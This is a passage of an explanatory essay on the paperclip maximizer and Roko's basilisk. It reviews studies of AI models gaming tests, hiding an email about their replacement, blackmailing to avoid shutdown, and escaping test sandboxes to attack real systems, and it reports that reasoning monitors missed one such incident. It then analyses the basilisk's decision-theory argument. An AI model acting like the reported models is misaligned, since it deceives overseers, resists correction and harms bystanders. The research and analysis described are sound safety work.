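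In Bostrom's story, programmers design the machine's goal system. Developers of a language model instead begin by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. To predict what people will write, the model has to learn a good deal about what they want and mean, but it doesn't need a goal of its own. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model at this stage is not an optimiser (a system that reliably steers towards some outcome) and has to be trained to act like one.

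They do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. In programming, the scores usually come from automated tests of the finished code.

Learning from human text largely deals with the problem of misunderstood instructions, but a model can interpret instructions correctly without pursuing what people want. Similarly, a student who copies in an exam knows what the examiner wanted but does something else. Reinforcement learning could produce this behavior in a model because it rewards high scores, and the score only approximates what the developers want.

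### The boat that never finished its race

The classic example is older than today's language models. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Dario Amodei and Jack Clark describe an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

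This is the factory version of the paperclip story on a small scale. People chose a measure that looked sensible, and the machine maximised it without doing what the measure was meant to capture, which researchers call reward hacking. But the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the things in the game stood for, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating, as METR argued in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

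### Models that can tell it's cheating

METR found that this excuse doesn't apply to newer systems. It tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on tasks in software and AI research. On a broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On a set of AI research tasks, where it could read the whole scoring program, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. It cheated in every run of one task. When asked to write a fast program, o3 once submitted one that found and returned the answer the scorer had already worked out. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

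Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR said that this prompt was rather contrived, and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were high. METR also paid people to do the same tasks, with more money for higher scores, but it knows of only one who cheated in this way.

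The behaviour has continued in models released since o3. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models from Anthropic and several Chinese companies 20 difficult programming problems from real projects, with three attempts at each. Gui had removed the solutions from the test environment and cut off internet access. Nearly every model searched for the solutions anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled and most often on the hardest problems. Some models kept searching after recognising that they were in a benchmark.

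The study probably overcounts cheating, because Gui's most serious category includes checking which software packages are installed, which an honest programmer might also do. Gui also chose problems hard enough to provoke cheating. Gui thinks the models learned to cheat in training environments that accidentally contained the answers, and doesn't regard the cheating as a sign of intelligence.

Reward hacking by a language model therefore differs somewhat from what the boat agent did. The boat agent maximised the score it had been trained on. In METR's tests, the users' wishes were usually clear, o3 could often state them correctly, and it received no reward for a high score. The most likely explanation is that o3 carried over a habit from training. This is closer to Yudkowsky's version of the story, where training produces something other than the intended goal, than to the version with the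 obedient factory.

### How often, and why?

The rates vary widely. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs, that always allowed both an honest solution and a shortcut. *SpecBench* (2026) includes results for three models on Kernel-Bench, where models write faster code for graphics chips, and ALE-Bench, where they solve optimisation puzzles from programming contests.

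| Source | What the models had to do | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Broad set of software tasks (o3 only) | 0.7% |
| METR | AI research tasks (o3 only) | about 30% |
| Thaman | Jobs with several steps, 13 models | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| *SpecBench* | Kernel-Bench, three models | 70.5% to 84%, depending on the model |
| *SpecBench* | ALE-Bench, three models | 44% on average |

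Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the 84% rate on Kernel-Bench. It was also among the 13 models in Thaman's study, none of which cheated in more than 13.9% of runs. Any single figure for how often AI cheats depends mostly on which tasks were chosen and what was counted as cheating.

Comparisons within one study are more informative, and they suggest that reinforcement learning contributes to the behavior. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant decided which messages its user should read, and one message recommended replacing it with a better assistant. The researchers measured cheating by how much more often the model hid this message than a similar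 one about replacing a different tool.

Every leading model they tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning. Cheating rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. It roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by an average of 43% in the others. Thaman found a bigger difference between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share the same initial training. The model trained mainly on examples cheated in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%.

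Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of reward. The two DeepSeek models differ in everything that happened after their initial training, and some of the earlier models in the other study weren't capable enough to cheat at the harder tasks. But the results all agree, and there is an obvious mechanism, since training reinforces any behavior that earns a high score, including cheating.

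MacDiarmid and colleagues found in a 2025 Anthropic study, which Thaman summarises, that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks could also go on to deceive people and sabotage work in other tests. Some changes to the training reduced this behaviour.

Some remedies reduce cheating. Thaman cut it by 88% by removing the opportunities for it, without making the models worse at their tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues substantially reduced it, but didn't eliminate it, by forbidding particular tricks or letting the model give up. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is riskier. METR warns that this also rewards cheating too subtle for the monitor to notice, so a fall in detected cases might mean that the cheating has become harder to detect.

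### Blackmail, money and the off switch

A program that cheats in tests is very different from one that seizes power to protect itself. The best-known evidence of self-preservation comes from Anthropic's 2025 simulations of office life. The Jerusalem Post describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 read company emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Such misconduct occurred in as many as 96% of the tests, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

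Critics call these scenarios contrived, with some justification. Anthropic's researchers wrote a plot in which a threatened machine finds a compromising secret. The 96% figure measures how one model continued that plot, and it isn't an estimate of how often anything similar would happen in a real office.

The cause is also in doubt. Instrumental convergence is one possible explanation. But according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes that the model picked up the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, Opus 4 was closer to imitating a familiar kind of story than to reasoning that survival was useful.

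A model that blackmails by imitation could do as much harm as one that blackmails by calculation, but it may be easier to correct. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from its newer models. That is encouraging, though training a model to behave well in one famous scenario can leave its behaviour in others unchanged. Anthropic has also run simulations in which models altered records or hid a change to some code. In some cases the model acted against its user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

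The clearest example of a model seeking resources happened by accident, outside any simulation. Anthropic's assessment from September 2026 covers four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. At one point Claude Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email account.

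This is the kind of reasoning from ends to means that Bostrom described, and nobody had told the model to look for money. But it was only trying to pay for a phone number. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task or tried to evade oversight. A paperclip maximizer always has a use for more resources because it can always make more paperclips. These exercises, however, ended when the model found the data. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with wide access to records and staff.

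### What happens to bystanders?

Mythos 5 eventually published malicious software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. It tested that explanation by returning to a chosen point in the record of a run, changing the evidence the model saw and letting it continue. Making it clearer that the network was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents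 partly to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. It also found that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

Other tests had similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from an isolated test environment.

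Even so, it goes too far to call these models completely indifferent. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, though this may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A paperclip maximizer would take the lack of permission into account only if it affected the chance of success.

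All these exercises asked a model to hack something, with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is therefore a better guide to more ordinary work, although its cases are much less dramatic. On real websites, including some run by American government agencies, Claude submitted sensitive forms, accessed data behind a fee or an access check, ran commands on a server and got round limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

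Most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This mildly resembles the paperclip maximizer's refusal to let anything get in its way. The false tip looks more like poor judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective.

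Such behaviour seems to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in less than 0.01% of its responses. At a million responses a day, that could still mean up to 100 cases daily.

The incidents also weaken the objection that tests are contrived. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30% of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% may mean little because they were right, but Mythos 5 had written the same thing about the real internet. If a model can mistake a real situation for a test, its behaviour in tests is better evidence of how it would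 act in real situations than critics allow.

### One goal or a hot mess?

The most distinctive thing about the paperclip maximizer is that everything it does serves one end. Hägele and colleagues tested whether the mistakes of language models look like that, or whether the models are simply a "hot mess" that follows no consistent aim. They typically gave a model the same question at least 30 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If its answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. In their formula,

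error = bias² + variance,

and a model's incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If it fails every time, all of the error is bias and the incoherence is 0%. If it passes half the time, the average score is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target of 1. The bias² and the variance are then both 0.25, so the incoherence is 50%.

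The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest.

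In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a mathematical function. As the models got bigger, their ability to identify the goal improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

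This is evidence against a simple reading of the paperclip story, but the researchers point out a large exception. They don't think the objectives in their tasks were meaningfully wrong. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting errors will come to dominate as models get more capable and other errors shrink. The paperclip story describes exactly this situation. Reward hacking also seems to be a consistent failure rather than a random one, since o3 cheated in every run of one task.

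The measure can also mislead, because "incoherent" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. In the example above, a model that passes the test nine times out of ten has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its incoherence is 90%. For a single test of this kind, incoherence always equals the pass rate. A very reliable model can therefore score high on incoherence, and a model that can't do the task at all and has no rival goal can score low. This doesn't account for the main result, because the longer and shorter attempts had similar success rates.

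The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones can keep at a task for far longer. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work on one exercise. Those runs aren't typical, since Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. They show that a current model can persist with one objective for more than a day, but not that it keeps the objective after the task ends.

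### What nobody can test yet

The first of the four predictions has the most support, if it is changed from literal obedience to cheating that the model can often recognise as cheating. Indifference to side effects also has some support, although models still respond to evidence that a target is real or off limits. Models have sought resources on a small scale, as a step within a task. The evidence for self-preservation comes mostly from staged scenarios and may reflect imitation. There is no good evidence that any of these models pursues one stable goal across tasks.

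It is much harder to test what a model would do with a realistic chance of total control, which is where the argument for convergence is strongest. Nobody can responsibly give a model that chance, and a capable model may recognise a fake one. A model waiting for a real opportunity would also behave well until it came, so good behaviour now can't rule out that a model is waiting.

Reading a model's written reasoning might expose such a plan, but the reasoning may be incomplete or slanted. Anthropic has built monitors that check this reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. When the company tried them on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything in it as unreal.

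## What is Roko's basilisk, and why does almost nobody accept it?

Roko's basilisk is an imagined AI that would punish particular people for not having helped to build it, whereas a paperclip maximizer would kill people because they were in its way. The basilisk would otherwise be benevolent, and its purpose in punishing people would be to make those who expected it build the AI sooner. A LessWrong user called Roko described it in July 2010. In legend a basilisk kills with a glance, and the name fits because Roko thought that knowing about the argument made a person more likely to be punished.

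### The altruist's burden

The idea came out of a discussion of how much people should give up for charity. On 22 July Roko posted *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden* (2010), which applied an idea from political economics to giving. A small group that stands to lose a lot will usually fight harder than a large group whose members each stand to gain a little. Someone who gives most of their money to an efficient charity helps billions of people slightly, and they don't notice, but the giver's friends, partner and children do and may retaliate. Roko wrote that his family relationships had suffered, and that somebody vital to work on existential risk was under pressure from a partner to do less of it.

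Some commenters told Roko to find friends who approved of giving, such as GiveWell's staff. Others asked whether the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), where he was an intern, needed donations at all. He also complained that a senior member of the institute had once criticised him for not being prepared, in theory, to be tortured for the cause. The person he meant, a former roommate, replied that they had been discussing thought experiments, and that the point had been to get Roko to exaggerate his altruism less.

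On 23 July Roko proposed a way out, in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The post is no longer on LessWrong, but RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a long and hostile account, includes extracts. The trick relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Roko took to mean that anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality. If the buyer has firmly resolved to give the winnings to AI research, one version of the buyer donates an enormous sum and the others lose only the price of a ticket. When someone asked whether he was doing this himself, Roko answered "sure".

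An altruist might need such a trick because of the basilisk. Roko raised "the ominous possibility" that a well-meaning superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. The future could then be pleasant for everyone who had ignored the problem and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers", perhaps the less generous half. The lottery ticket was supposed to count as giving the full 100%.

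Roko had in mind the AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko concluded that this goal was unsafe, and he wanted a design that couldn't use threats against people who work on existential risk. A commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than more money. "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," Roko replied, as Rob Bensinger recalls in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015). Popular versions of the story usually end with the advice to help build the AI, the opposite of what Roko recommended.

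### Five premises

Without the lottery ticket, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will one day build a superintelligence that wants what is good for humanity.
2. It would prefer to have been built sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
3. It can work out in detail how particular people in the past thought, and can punish either them or accurate simulations of them.
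4. A punishment that it will carry out later can influence what people do now, if they can predict it.
5. It therefore punishes those who knew that it might exist and didn't do all they could to help. It leaves everyone else alone, because a threat can't influence someone who has never heard of it.

The second premise explains why a benevolent machine might consider torture. If it could have prevented all those deaths, arriving a year earlier would have saved about 55 million lives. To someone who only adds up gains and losses, tormenting a few hundred donors who gave too little might look justified. Roko admitted it would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

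The fourth premise is the strangest because the blackmailer doesn't exist yet, so it can't send a threat. By the time it does exist, the people it wants to influence will have already made their choices. Roko thought the threat could work anyway because of an idea in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

### Newcomb's problem

The idea is easiest to understand through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A predictor shows you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already guessed your choice, and it put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, whichever option people choose.

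If your choice counts as evidence of what the predictor guessed, the expected winnings are:

- **Opaque box only:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- **Both boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory compares the options this way and recommends taking one box. With these amounts, one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory, which has the most support among specialists, still recommends taking both boxes. It counts only the effects of a choice, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both gets you $1,000 more either way, $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. People who take one box reply that those who reason like this nearly always get only $1,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has set out to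 reward irrational people, and that becoming irrational after the prediction has been made doesn't help.

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, you should also take one box, but for a different reason. To predict you so well, the predictor must have worked through reasoning very like your own. Yudkowsky thinks you should choose as if you were deciding the result of that reasoning both in your head and in the predictor's model of you.

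This is more persuasive when an agent faces an exact copy of itself. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* describes a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two causal reasoners both defect and get $1 each. But exact copies will make the same move, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each, and a timeless reasoner therefore cooperates. Neither copy affects the other, and they could move centuries apart.

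Cooperation of this kind, between agents who can predict but not affect each other, is called acausal trade. The theory behind it is unfinished. RationalWiki points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper describes what a timeless decision theory should achieve without giving a complete version of one. The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed an improved theory, in which an agent chooses a general policy instead of a single action, but nobody has fully formalized that yet either.

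### From a prediction to a threat

Roko noticed that agents who can make deals in this way might also be able to make threats. LessWrong illustrates this with Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, an AI that doesn't exist yet. Bob's program makes it do things Alice likes if she left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read the program and is certain that somebody will run it one day. So she leaves the money, although Bob has never done anything to her.

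If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could see from its program that she was safe, because Bob would regard her past choice as fixed. But if Bob follows a timeless theory, it may treat Alice's accurate model of it as a second copy of its own reasoning. It can then see that she pays only because it is the kind of agent that would punish her for refusing, which gives it a reason to be that kind of agent.

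The basilisk is like Newcomb's problem in that one party acts on a prediction of the other, but Newcomb's problem is much easier for the person choosing. You know the rules and the predictor's 99% success rate, and you don't have to predict anyone. The predictor has also finished its work before you choose, so it can't back out. With the basilisk, a person has to predict a machine that nobody has designed, and the machine must later use resources to respond to a choice that is already in the past. Nobody has a figure like the 99% for how well people can predict a superintelligence.

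### Why the threat fails

Commenters on LessWrong immediately objected that the AI would have no reason to follow through. Once it exists, torturing people would use up resources without changing whether they had donated. This objection is decisive if the AI reasons causally. Yudkowsky conceded on Reddit in 2014 that it isn't decisive for theories like his own, since an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise against its later interests might also bind itself to carry out a threat. Governments with nuclear weapons similarly try to commit to retaliation that would be pointless once their own cities were gone, hoping the commitment will prevent an attack.

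A deterrent works only if the other side's behaviour depends on whether the commitment is real. Suppose that Alice's help is worth G to Bob. Let h₁ be the chance that she helps if Bob really is an agent that would punish her, h₀ the chance that she helps if it isn't, and C the expected cost of carrying out punishments. For Bob, being the punishing kind is then worth

(h₁ − h₀) × G − C.

In the story, Alice has read the program. She is certain to help Bob if it would punish her and not to help otherwise, so h₁ − h₀ is 1. Because she helps, Bob never has to punish her, so C is zero and the threat is worth all of G.

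Suppose that instead of Alice we have someone who has read about the basilisk on the internet, and that there is a 10% chance that fear makes this reader donate. The fear comes from the story, not from the AI's program, which nobody has written yet, so the chance is 10% whether or not the real AI would punish anyone. The difference in the chance of a donation is therefore zero, and being the punishing kind is worth −C. An AI would do better to let people be afraid and not punish them.

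Yudkowsky made much the same point on Reddit. An AI that could influence people in this way would do much better if they believed in the blackmail without it using any resources to carry it out, and people can't tell whether it would follow through. He thought that "literally nobody on Earth" knew enough to be blackmailed like this, even if they were trying to be.

Even if a superintelligence could simulate the reader perfectly, it would learn only what the reader did. The reader still could not have foreseen what the AI would do, and the threat depends on that foresight. This objection is decisive, and it doesn't require settling the arguments about ethics, copies or the right decision theory.

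### Refusing to pay

Ignoring threats as a matter of policy is a good defence, even for someone who could read Bob's program. If Bob can predict Alice well, it will predict that threatening her achieves nothing. If it can't predict her that well, it can't tie its punishment to her reasoning either. An AI that could tell people apart would have a reason to threaten only those who give in. Yudkowsky wrote in his first response to Roko that the obvious solution was to accept good acausal trades and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail".

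He has since given an example of a less absolute policy. Two people can share $10 if they agree how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. One of them demands $6 and refuses to accept less. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would agree to the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average the person demanding $6 then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better by asking for half. Yudkowsky also loses when the deal falls through, but people who know his policy have no reason to make the demand.

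LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has proved that agents following timeless or updateless decision theory would resist blackmail. Nobody has shown that they would give in, either, and if they did, that would be a good reason to look for a better theory. In the meantime, people can refuse. As RationalWiki points out, decision theories aren't binding on people, and anyone who gets a terrible result from one can stop using it.

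### Rival basilisks, copies and kindness

Another objection comes from the debate about Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. Critics answer that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. We can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who helped to build it. If the chance of Roko's AI is p, the chance of its opposite is q, and either would do harm L to each person it punishes, then helping lowers a person's expected harm by (p − q) × L. The threat therefore gives people no reason to help unless they have some reason to think that p is greater than q. Roko accepted this objection in 2020.

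This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because if L is enormous, even a tiny difference between p and q would matter. One LessWrong commenter suggested that Roko's version is more likely than its rivals because everybody thinks of it first. Another replied that what seems obvious to people who know almost nothing about future AIs will have very little influence on which AIs come to exist. The reply seems right, but a frightened reader would still have to trust that the two chances are almost exactly equal.

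The premise about simulation is doubtful in two ways. To punish the dead, an AI would have to reconstruct their minds from whatever traces were left, and much of the information no longer exists. The threat would also have worked only if they had cared what happened to their copies. Yudkowsky believes that a good enough copy of you is you. Those who disagree have no selfish reason to fear what happens to a copy, although they might pity it. But neither doubt applies to readers who are still alive when the AI arrives, because it could punish them directly, and some researchers now expect a superintelligence within a few years.

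Roko's AI was also supposed to be benevolent. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, since torture is contrary to ordinary human values. He wrote that if he had expected some design to behave like that, he would have built a different one. This rules out the version Roko posted, because an AI that did what humanity would want on reflection wouldn't torture people for donating too little. It doesn't rule out every variant, since a cruel or indifferent AI might also want to have been built sooner, but those variants still fail because the victims couldn't know whether the threat was real.

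A few months after the post, Roko put the danger at about 1 in 500. If the argument depended on five independent and equally likely premises, each would need a probability of about 29% to give that figure. That is much too high for the fourth premise, and probably for the third.

### "Listen to me very closely, you idiot"

Yudkowsky's reaction made the post famous. His reply began, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," and went on in capitals to say that nobody should think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out their threats. Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute was already having "terrible nightmares" about the idea. *Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025) attributes Roko's sentence to Yudkowsky, who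 was only quoting it, and so makes Yudkowsky appear to vouch for the story.

Within four hours, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the comments. He wrote in a notice that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko left the site and deleted everything else he had written there. He later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

Yudkowsky regarded the post as a potential information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Instructions for making a deadly virus are an information hazard to the public, while a description of an assault may be one only to somebody with a particular trauma. An information hazard that harms whoever perceives it is called a "basilisk", a name that comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals paint a mind-destroying image on walls. The blackmail argument fits the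 strict definition of an information hazard only if it is true, and can do no more than frighten people if it is false.

Yudkowsky later said that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and that removing the post was a huge mistake. He denied ever having thought Roko was right. He had been shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly published it. Yudkowsky also feared that some repaired version might work, and he saw no reason to take even a small risk when reading about such ideas had no benefit.

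His first comment partly supports this account. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough to be in danger, and he wasn't sure he knew enough himself. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Anyone who read only that comment could reasonably conclude that he took the threat seriously. He probably rejected Roko's story but feared a better version of it.

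The ban helped spread the argument it was meant to suppress. Secrecy made the argument more interesting, and other websites began to explain it. For years the main source was RationalWiki, whose editors say they started getting emails from distressed LessWrong readers who had nowhere else to ask about it. LessWrong's moderators had been deleting the counterarguments along with everything else. One angry user threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time LessWrong censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe slightly more likely.

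The former roommate, who was visiting FHI when the two lived together in Oxford, said that Roko's post was based on garbled versions of the roommate's work there. The roommate thought Yudkowsky meant well by deleting the post, but that the deletion led more people to read and think about the idea than if he had done nothing. Bostrom writes in his typology of information hazards that often "the best response is no response". A commenter on Bensinger's post points out that successful censorship leaves no trace, so we can't judge from one famous failure how often it works.

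### How many people believed it?

In July 2014 David Auerbach introduced the basilisk to a much wider audience in a Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that the idea was dangerous only to people who accepted all of its premises, but that at least some LessWrong members did. LessWrong replies that neither Slate nor anyone else who repeated the claim produced evidence for it beyond the ban. The ban also stopped members from saying publicly what they thought, and it stayed in force until October 2015.

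Better evidence came the following year, when the 2016 survey of LessWrong users included a long set of questions about the basilisk. About 1,500 people answered each of these three:

| Question | Yes | Yes, with a qualification | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 5.1% | 23.1% | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt anxious about it? | 8.8% | 11.8% | 79.4% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 1.8% | 3.7% | 94.5% |

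The qualification on the first question was that the argument's conclusions don't apply for other reasons, and on the other two it was that the respondent worries about everything.

The 5.1% amounts to 75 people, eight of whom also said they didn't know what the thought experiment was. A few per cent of people will agree with almost anything in an anonymous survey, so the number of real believers was probably even smaller. But some believers may have been too embarrassed to say so, and people chose whether to take part. The 23.1% are harder to interpret, because they may have thought that the reasoning was valid but that one of its premises was false, in which case the argument gave them no reason to expect punishment.

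Of the 804 respondents who had worried about the basilisk, 88% had never worried for more than about an hour at a time. Thirteen had worried for a month or more, and four of them said it had lasted for years. So the reports of distressed readers are credible, but they involve few people. Auerbach had quoted a friend's suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the chances much more.

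A few people have publicly taken the basilisk seriously. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI, said that people were foolish not to. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a fringe group called the Zizians, was preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had blogged about coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture LaSota until the end of the universe for continuing to try to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, because the machines punish someone for trying to help humanity. It shows that the rival basilisks imagined in the philosophical objection can frighten people too, though LaSota's fear doesn't explain what the group went on to do.

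### Is it an effective altruist idea?

Albert Burneko's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026) describes the basilisk as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists" and treats this as common knowledge. The association has some historical basis. Roko wrote his post for people who wanted to give efficiently, a year before effective altruism had a name, and it was about how much they owed to reducing existential risk. LessWrong was also once a common way into the movement, so many effective altruists must have heard of the basilisk.

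On the forum where the basilisk argument started, only about one respondent in twenty called it correct without qualification. Karnofsky and Bostrom did not use it in their reasons for taking AI risk seriously. They appealed to concern for other people, whereas the basilisk relies on a donor's fear of being tortured. The popular version also implies that people should help build the AI sooner, contrary to what many effective altruists who worry about AI want, which is for companies to slow down.

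Some critics suspect that MIRI profited from the fear. Bensinger notes that websites describe the basilisk as an argument "used" to raise money but never give an example. In the 2016 survey, people who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. But they reported giving only $6,601 in total, around 5% of all reported donations, which roughly matches their 5% share of respondents. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to have come across the basilisk and to support MIRI.

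Other critics use the basilisk to discredit warnings about AI in general. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post, calls it an unhinged "belief" and stresses that it first appeared on a forum run by Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is true, but Yudkowsky also banned it. Bensinger distinguishes between using a bad philosophical argument to extort money and owning a blog where somebody else once posted one, and only the second describes Yudkowsky.

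Burneko's more interesting complaint is that people at AI companies warn of extinction while treating the technology as inevitable, and that the basilisk encourages the same resignation by making the future look already settled. This may be a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't fit Roko, who thought people could choose which AI to build and wanted them not to build this one.

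## Why do these stories spread, and why do people laugh at them?

Most people hear these thought experiments in a sentence or two: a machine destroys the world to make paperclips, or a future machine tortures you because you didn't help to build it. Few arguments about AI are still recognisable at that length. Carlsmith's argument has separate claims about incentives, misaligned agents and loss of control, so it is hard to shorten that much, and people rarely repeat it in casual conversation.

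### Paperclips and the end of the world

The paperclip story is easy to remember because a trivial cause leads to a total catastrophe. A story about steel would make the same logical point, but listeners can imagine why somebody would want a great deal of steel. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang retells a version by Elon Musk with the same disproportion, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields.

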